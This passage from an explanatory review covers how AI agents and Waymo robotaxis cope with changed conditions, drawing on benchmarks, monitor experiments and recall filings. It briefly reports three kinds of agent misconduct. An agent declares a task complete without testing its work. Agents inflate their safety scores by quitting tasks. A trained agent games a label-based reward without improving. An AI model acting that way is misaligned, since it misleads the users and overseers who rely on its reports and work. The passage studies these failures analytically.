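| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 15.2% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 27.8% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 40.7% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 28.1% |

Average success fell from 84.1% to 53.4%, so the failure rate almost tripled. On the other two sets, average success fell from 63.6% to 37.6% and from 56.2% to 39.8%. A model's success on the original tasks did not reliably predict its success after the changes. GPT-5.4-mini did better than Kimi-2.6 before the changes and much worse after them.

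The researchers deliberately chose changes that defeat a working solution, so these figures don't measure how often everyday changes break an agent. They also left out the hardest cases by discarding changes that GPT-5.5 could not overcome in eight attempts. Still, GPT-5.5, acting as a judge, rated 72% of the changes 4 or 5 out of 5 for how plausibly they could occur in practice.

### Noticing a change and understanding it

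When Singh and colleagues added a description of the change to the instructions, without explaining how to deal with it, the models recovered on average 72% of the success they had lost. The models therefore seem to have lost most of that success because they failed to work out what had changed.

The researchers also had GPT-5.5 label each step of the attempts. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised that something was unexpected about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of attempts, but Grok-4.20's main difficulty came after that. It identified the cause in 55.3% of attempts and found a way around it in 47.1%, compared with 78.5% and 77.5% for GPT-5.5.

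These percentages include recognition at any point in an attempt, so they don't measure how often an agent noticed the change before acting on its old plan. In all eight examples that Singh and colleagues describe in detail, the first sign of trouble was the result of an action that followed the old plan. Such an action does little harm in a test environment, but elsewhere it could send money to the wrong account before the agent notices anything wrong.

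An agent also has to look at its results to get this kind of warning. In one example, GPT-5.5 built a login service, confirmed that the file existed and declared the task complete. It never started the service, which would have failed immediately because a database setting had changed.

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, found a similar gap between seeing and using information. They planted complete solutions in the agents' environments. On one set of terminal tasks, agents came across the solutions in 79–81% of runs but used them in only 37–50% of cases. This is weaker evidence of poor adaptation, since an agent might have reason to distrust a ready-made answer or might regard using it as cheating. But it suggests that seeing useful information doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it.

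### Quitting when a task looks risky

Bonagiri and colleagues tested the simplest response to uncertainty, which is to stop, on 144 tasks in which a harmless request leaves out something important. In one, a user asks the agent to move all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. A language model simulated the tools and chose circumstances that made mistakes more likely. The same model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

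Telling the agents they could quit raised safety by 0.17 points on average across 12 models. A stronger instruction required them to quit if, for example, they could not rule out harm from any available action or needed more information to act safely. It raised safety by 0.40 points and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

That average loss is small partly because several open models almost never quit, and some became slightly more helpful. For the six commercial models, the average loss was 0.10. The table shows their results with the stronger instruction. The values in the random quitting column are calculated, as explained below.

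| Model | Tasks quit | Safety before | Safety after | Safety if quitting at random | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 | 2.22 | 2.45 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 | 1.87 | 2.11 | −0.31 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48% | 0.88 | 1.55 | 1.90 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 28% | 0.88 | 1.24 | 1.48 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 0.85 | 1.14 | 1.25 | +0.06 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.93 | −0.06 |

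An attempt with no risky action scores 3 for safety, so an agent that quits immediately gets a perfect safety score. If Claude 4 Sonnet had quit a random 72% of the tasks before doing anything and handled the rest as it did before, its average safety score would have been 0.72 × 3 + 0.28 × 1.01, or about 2.44, which is higher than the 2.22 it achieved. The same is true of every model in the table except GPT-5, so for the other five, the safety gain is no larger than inaction alone could produce. These five may have taken some risky steps before they quit.

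GPT-5 gained 0.33 points, compared with 0.14 from random quitting. It may have been better at picking out the dangerous tasks, or the warning may have made it more careful in the tasks it completed.

The helpfulness scores also need careful interpretation because they don't measure task completion. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 104 of the 144 tasks. The remaining 40 could have earned at most 120 points for helpfulness, but its average score implies a total of about 149. The evaluator must have given some credit to attempts that ended in quitting, perhaps because the agent explained the problem clearly, which a user might well value even though the task was unfinished.

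In this experiment, quitting ended the task and the agent learned nothing. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that asking a question would often be better. If the agent had asked which Bitcoin address to use, received an answer and carried on, it would have briefly returned to learning. The tasks also tested unclear instructions rather than changed environments, so the results are only indirect evidence of how quitting would work after a change.

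### Exploring before the task

An agent can also learn how an environment works before it gets a task there. In Chen and colleagues' main method, one language model invents several kinds of user, such as a first-time visitor who tries to search for a flight without choosing a date. An agent then explores a website in each role. After every action, the system writes a short rule about what happened, for example that clicking "Go" opens a calendar. Another model removes trivial and repeated rules, and the agent reads the rest whenever it works on that site.

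They tested the method on 812 tasks on websites that imitate real types of site. The exploring agent visited each site ten times, taking up to 30 steps per visit. The table shows success rates for two OpenAI models, both much weaker than current models.

| Website | Tasks | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 with rules | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 187 | 37% | 33% | 18% | 26% |
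| Shop administration | 182 | 31% | 27% | 12% | 14% |
| GitLab (software projects) | 180 | 48% | 45% | 9% | 18% |
| Map | 109 | 28% | 31% | 12% | 19% |
| Reddit | 106 | 29% | 42% | 8% | 14% |
| Several sites in one task | 48 | 2% | 23% | 12% | 12% |

GPT-4.1's improvement from 2% to 23% on tasks that involve several sites, which Chen and colleagues emphasise, represents only about ten more successes. On the three sites with the most tasks, GPT-4.1 did worse with the rules than without them. Chen and colleagues report that its overall success rate rose from 30% to 35%, but weighting each row by its number of tasks gives a smaller rise, from 33.8% to 34.6%. The same calculation for GPT-4o mini matches the reported rise from 12% to 18%, so the benefit for the weaker model is clearer.

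Exploration used about 7 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per website. Spread over the 180 GitLab tasks, that is about 39,000 tokens per task, but an agent with only one task on a site would use all 7 million for that task. Exploration does not require a strong model, since GPT-4o mini did as well with rules it had discovered itself as with rules from GPT-4.1.

Chen and colleagues suggest that on simple sites the rules add little that a model could not have guessed, while the longer context hinders it. This is a good argument for exploring only when a site is unfamiliar. Their agent always explores, but they propose that future systems include a controller to decide whether an environment is complex and unfamiliar enough to be worth exploring, which is the job of a detector.

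The success rates leave out anything that went wrong during exploration. Exploring a copy of a shopping site is harmless, but on a live site an agent that clicks a button to see what it does might place an order.

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) treats exploration as a learnable skill. Training that rewards only finished tasks tends to make agents commit to a plan too early. The proposed training also rewards agents for discovering, before they receive a task, what an environment contains and what their actions do there.

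### Learning from results

Other agents learn from the consequences of their own decisions. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) replays several weeks of real news, market prices and social media posts to agents that wake from time to time and act. In two of its eight tasks, an agent can later find out whether it was right. One task is to issue alerts about news that is about to move a prediction market, and the other is to pick Reddit posts that will become popular.

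The researchers compared agents that received no help in learning with two other arrangements. In the first, the system adds a daily record of the agent's past decisions and their outcomes to the agent's context. In the second, three copies of the agent run side by side, and each day only the decisions of the copy with the best results so far count. This improves the system's choices without teaching the agents anything.

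Jin and colleagues scored the decisions with versions of F1, a measure that falls when an agent raises false alarms or misses real events. The table shows their results on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over two models and three ways of deciding when to wake.

| Arrangement | News alerts | Popular posts |
|---|---|---|
| No added learning | 13.1 | 35.4 |
| Daily record of outcomes | 13.6 | 43.6 |
| Best of three copies | 12.9 | 42.1 |

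Neither arrangement made much difference to the news alerts. On the Reddit task, choosing the best copy helped in all six combinations of model and waking method, and the daily record helped in five. But repeated runs of the same agent often differed by more than these gains. Some agents also ran out of budget before the test ended, so not all agents faced the same events.

The daily record may help less when an agent has already settled into a bad routine. On the Reddit task, agents often chose how long to sleep at the start and hardly changed it afterwards. One agent that woke every 12 hours scored 5.5, while runs of the same model that woke every six hours scored 38. Starting three copies gives the system a chance to abandon such a routine in the first few days, though it raised costs by about 60% on average.

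Both arrangements run every day, whether or not conditions have changed. They are closer to the constant learning discussed earlier for robots than to having an agent stop its task when a detector signals a change.

### Retraining on changed environments

Singh and colleagues also tested whether retraining could help an agent handle changes better. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, by trial and error on 8,000 terminal tasks. For some versions of the model, half of these tasks had a broken assumption. They tested each version on the same 140 pairs as before, none of which had appeared in training.

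| Training tasks | Success on original tasks | Success on changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| 8,000 ordinary | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| 4,000 ordinary, plus changed versions of 4,000 others | 56.2% | 27.6% |
| 4,000 ordinary, plus changed versions of the same 4,000 | 59.8% | 29.5% |

Practising only ordinary tasks helped mainly with those tasks. Replacing half of them with changed tasks more than doubled success under changed conditions, without reducing success on ordinary tasks. Every trained version practised the same number of tasks, so the gain comes from what the model practised rather than how much. The agents worked alone in the test, so help from a teacher could not have inflated their scores.

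This is better evidence of a real improvement through learning than the quitting or memory experiments. However, the same automated system produced the changes in both training and the test, which may have made the test easier. On changed tasks from another source, success rose only from 2.7% to 5.0%. The agents also did all their learning before they met the changes in the test, and no detector triggered retraining.

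Requiring the agent to label the purpose of each command, such as "inspect", "diagnose" or "verify", raised success on changed tasks further, to 37.9%. The researchers then added a small reward for attempting a new fix when the agent had first responded to a failure with a step labelled as diagnosis or revision. The agent used those labels soon after 88% of failures, up from 32%, but its success on changed tasks fell to 25.1%. The reward did not depend on whether the diagnosis was correct, and the agent apparently learned to use the labels without getting better at finding the cause of a failure.

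### Interrupting before the harm is done

The timing of any response matters because later learning can't reverse some actions. Wang and colleagues measured this with 32 small office tasks, such as updating an order after a refund request. They ran each task three times and, in 72 of the 96 runs, deliberately altered one of the agent's decisions, for example by making it select the wrong order or skip a check of the refund policy. Every update left a permanent record, so the agent could later correct an order it had wrongly changed but could not erase the record of the change.

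The researchers added three kinds of help. First, the agent could repair its work after an evaluator reported that the finished run had failed. Next, a monitor read the agent's actions and results during the run and interrupted when it found a mistake. Finally, the system showed the agent the first step that had gone wrong. The table shows the reported percentages converted to numbers of runs.

| Help given | Correct final result | No unsafe operation | Both | Average steps |
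|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 of 96 | 48 of 96 | 24 of 96 | 8.0 |
| Repair afterwards | 95 of 96 | 48 of 96 | 48 of 96 | 16.1 |
| Repair and interruption | 94 of 96 | 84 of 96 | 82 of 96 | 12.5 |
| Repair, interruption and location of the first mistake | 96 of 96 | 84 of 96 | 84 of 96 | 11.2 |

Repair afterwards corrected nearly every final result but left the number of runs with an unsafe operation at 48. Interrupting the agent reduced that number to 12. In those 12 runs, the agent had already taken an irreversible action before the monitor's next check. Checking before each irreversible action might have prevented some of these unsafe operations.

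With interruption, the agent took more steps than it did with no help and finished almost all its tasks correctly, so it didn't become safer by doing less. No person acted in its place either. But detection would be harder in practice than it was in this experiment. The monitor found all 72 mistakes the researchers had planted and raised no false alarms in the 24 clean runs, whereas Singh and colleagues' agents often failed to understand a change even when the evidence was on the screen. The experiment also didn't test mistakes caused by unfamiliar conditions, and the agent carried nothing it learned over to later runs.

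### The missing combined test

None of these studies tests whether combining automatic detection, a stop and lasting learning in one agent reduces its incorrect actions. Wang and colleagues come closest, with automatic detection, interruption and a count of unsafe runs, but their agent repairs only the current task.

Singh and colleagues' method could supply the conditions for such a test. An agent would meet a changed environment, stop when a result was not what it expected, explore, and save what it found. It would then face a different task affected by the same change. Researchers could compare the four arrangements of a fair test described earlier, using exploration as the form of learning, and count harmful commands as well as failed tasks.

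## Waymo's robotaxis: stopping, withdrawing from service and updating

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis that make more than half a million trips a week, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The taxis have met unfamiliar conditions that no experimenter chose, including a power cut, roadworks and a police roadblock. There were no control groups to compare them with.

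A Waymo car can slow down, stop or request advice from remote staff when its software has low confidence. Waymo can also withdraw the whole fleet from a type of road while engineers change the software. In 2026, people, not a detector in a car, decided on these withdrawals after incidents. The cars don't retrain themselves on the road. Their driving changes when Waymo releases new software.

### What one car does when it is unsure

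When a car can't tell how to proceed, it automatically contacts a remote operations team, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The team gives advice but doesn't drive. Only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped car, The Star reports in *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). About 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026. Waymo puts the typical one-way connection delay at 150 to 250 milliseconds, so a car's wait depends mainly on whether someone is free to answer.

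A remote worker's answer resolves one situation without changing the driving policy, so the next car at the same junction may send the same request. The advice can also be wrong. Senator Markey's office questioned seven companies about their remote staff and reports that all seven claimed their cars would ignore dangerous advice. A federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on that claim.

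### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and wait for an answer. In a filing to California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The cars had no notable trouble with the signals for the first few hours, but at about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood still at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

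The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they could not proceed without outside help, nearly two per car. Heavy traffic and other drivers caused some of these stops. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, so at most 63 stops ended with someone retrieving the car. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than 23 stops per 100 crossings.

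Many of the requests may have been unnecessary, since the cars were designed to handle dark signals and usually did. But a car that drove on after staff answered might have acted differently without the answer. Waymo points out that nobody can be sure whether a car needed help unless they review the individual stop.

Standing still was not always safe. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. Getting the cars moved was also hard. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and waited 53 minutes at least once, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

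Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a system that pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower category of automation than one that keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stop.

### When every car asks at once

A small team can serve a large fleet if the cars need help at different times, but a shared cause, such as a power cut, can overwhelm it. Suppose each of 829 cars has a 1% chance of needing help at any moment, independently of the others. About eight cars would need help on average, and 20 available staff would almost always be enough. If a power cut then left half the cars needing help at once, the same 20 people would face about 415 requests. The staffing and percentages are invented for illustration.

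The queue also keeps growing as long as requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. If each of the 20 people needs a minute per request and 30 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by ten a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait ten minutes. The formula for human burden in the robot-arm experiments leaves out this waiting time because it includes only the helper's work.

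Waiting cars can create further requests. Smith noticed in images of the power cut that some robotaxis were blocking others. Smith suggests that staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent, and speculates that poor handling of the queue lengthened the delays. A power cut that also took down the mobile network could have left the cars without any help.

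Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the episode was an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. Nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service, which supports his view. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that Waymo's director of product management said at a city hearing in March 2026 that the company can increase its remote staff to match demand. Any increase on the day of the power cut was evidently too small or too late.

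Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. The alert covers the whole fleet because a single request is routine, but hundreds of similar ones show that something has changed across the city. Waymo can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives cars there more context, so they send fewer requests. This should reduce false alarms, but it could also increase missed detections if a car crosses a junction where it should have asked.

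### The first freeway withdrawal

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), the company gave the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, its account of what went wrong the following spring. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) covers the events of the autumn, drawing on a later recall filing.

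| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six incidents, cars drive past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix |
| From April 20 | Waymo's Field Safety Committee reviews the incidents and restricts freeway driving until it has better ways to handle closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| May 19 | The committee restricts freeway driving again |
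| June 16 | Waymo starts to install new software |
| June 25 | Waymo starts to resume freeway driving |
| October 1 to November 6 | Cars enter closed freeway lanes in eight incidents |
| November 9 | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| November 11 | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| November 17 | News of the ban and of Waymo's nationwide freeway pause becomes public |

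Waymo attributes the May incidents to software that either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. A better detector of construction zones would help with the first problem, but not with the second, where the car recognises the zone and still drives in.

The committee acted quickly in May, but only after the errors had happened, much like Costa and Botelho's forced switch. Of the 13 incidents in April and May, 12 happened on two days. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same roadworks, so an error can happen seven times before anyone intervenes. If Waymo had closed the stretch of road to its other cars after the first incident on each of those two days, it could have prevented up to ten of the 12, provided the cars arrived far enough apart.

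The freeway restriction lasted 37 days and prevented further freeway errors only by keeping the cars off freeways. Technopolis News reports that without freeways, some trips on the peninsula south of San Francisco took 45 minutes to over an hour. Some passengers presumably took longer rides on city streets, where the cars can also make mistakes, and others may have gone with a human driver. The overall effect on safety depends on how many did each.

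Waymo's June update improved the cars' recognition of construction zones and gave those zones higher priority, which changes how the cars act. It also made the cars slow down when they detect that they may be in such a zone, identified planned closures better in advance, and made more remote help available to cars that enter a zone. The update therefore combined all three effects of a switch, which are better driving, less exposure and more human help. Even a clear fall in errors after June would not have shown which of them was responsible.

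### Closed lanes again

Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* describes a gradual return of public rides, starting in Phoenix. By October, cars were entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that on November 6, after eight incidents in 37 days, Waymo released an update to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered lanes coned off for construction.

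Sources disagree on the order of these events. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates an incident with three cars on Route 101 to November 5, before the update. The recall filing dates what appears to be the same incident to November 9, after the update. The filing is probably more accurate, since it is Waymo's own account and its date is less flattering to the company.

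In another incident, highway patrol cars were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 when a Waymo car tried to overtake them and briefly drove onto the shoulder. This may be a different fault from the one in May. The June software improved the response to emergency vehicles only when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone, but police can also slow traffic outside construction zones.

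California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering construction zones despite the earlier restriction and fixes. Its order applies only in California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets. Freeways had been open to its cars in five of 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The regulator sets these conditions, whereas in June Waymo decided for itself when to resume.

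The same kind of error happened again after the June update, but it is unknown whether it became rarer. Waymo's filings describe 13 incidents in April and May and 11 between October 1 and November 9, but these counts are hard to compare without knowing how far the cars drove on freeways or how many closures they passed. The fleet had also grown. The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and the November recall covered 4,488, or 16% more. The autumn count also starts more than three months after the cars returned to freeways.

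In May, Waymo said its cars safely navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, as SFist (2026) reports. This is the only published figure for how often the cars meet roadworks. At that rate, they would have passed through construction zones about 400,000 times in the 40 days to November 9, or roughly 36,000 times for each reported incident. But most of those zones were probably on city streets, so the figure is of little help in estimating the risk at a closed freeway lane, which could be far higher.

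### Detecting, stopping and resuming

Waymo filed two recalls on November 19, one over closed freeway lanes and one over junctions where a person directs traffic. Such recalls normally mean new software, because Waymo owns the cars and updates them itself. Together with the earlier recalls, these two show failures at several points in the loop of detecting, stopping and resuming.

| Recall | What the cars did | State of the fix |
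|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | Moved off while the bus still had its lights flashing or stop arm out | Update finished in November 2025, but NHTSA is examining whether it worked |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | Detected a flooded lane and slowed but did not always stop | Tighter weather limits by April 20; a full fix was still in development when Waymo filed the recall |
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | Entered construction zones and drove at speed | Update finished on June 29 |
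| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | Entered closed lanes and kept driving | No fix as of November 30; the cars stay off freeways |
| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | Did not always obey people directing traffic | Update finished on November 6 |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that slowed but did not stop after detecting a flooded lane they might not be able to get through, so the fallback failed even though the detector had worked. Waymo's first remedy was to keep the cars away from such conditions, as on freeways.

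The school bus fault lies in deciding when to resume driving. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus moved off too soon. The recall for manual traffic control may involve a similar problem. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer. If the car drops an instruction to stop whenever it loses sight of the officer, a passing truck could set the car moving.

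Waymo's errors around school buses also continued after an update. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo said every car had the new software. The fix was incomplete, but it may still have helped. The fleet may have passed many more school buses in the year after the update than in the whole period before it, so the error rate per bus could have fallen even as the number of incidents rose.

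### Why 82% fewer injury crashes doesn't settle the question

Waymo says its driverless cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over the same distance. This figure compares Waymo's whole service with human drivers. Measuring the effect of stopping or updating would require comparing Waymo's cars with similar cars that never stopped to ask for help, or that still had the old software.

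Without the stops, there might have been more than 18 crashes, say 30, if stopping prevents collisions, or fewer, say 15, if other drivers run into cars that stop unexpectedly. The 82% figure is compatible with both. Waymo credits its cars with reducing crashes from "human impairment, distraction, or error". A computer doesn't drink or look at a phone, so it would have that advantage even if it couldn't detect unfamiliar conditions.

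The figure also leaves out most of the errors described above. Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the 11 closed-lane incidents in the autumn, so they don't affect the injury-crash rate. A car that stands still in front of an ambulance doesn't affect it either, unless this causes a crash that injures someone.

Waymo could measure the effect of an update by installing it on a random half of the fleet and letting both halves drive the same roads. But the errors are so rare that the test would take a long time. At the autumn rate of eight incidents in 37 days, the half with the old software would have about four in that time. If the update halved the risk, the updated half would have about two, a difference that could easily arise by chance. By a standard calculation, Waymo would need about 68 incidents for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, which would take around 14 months.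 Incidents tend to come in clusters, so the test would probably take even longer.

Such a trial would also leave half the fleet with a known fault. Simulating past incidents would be faster and safer, as would freeway tests with a trained specialist behind the wheel, which Waymo has continued during the pause.
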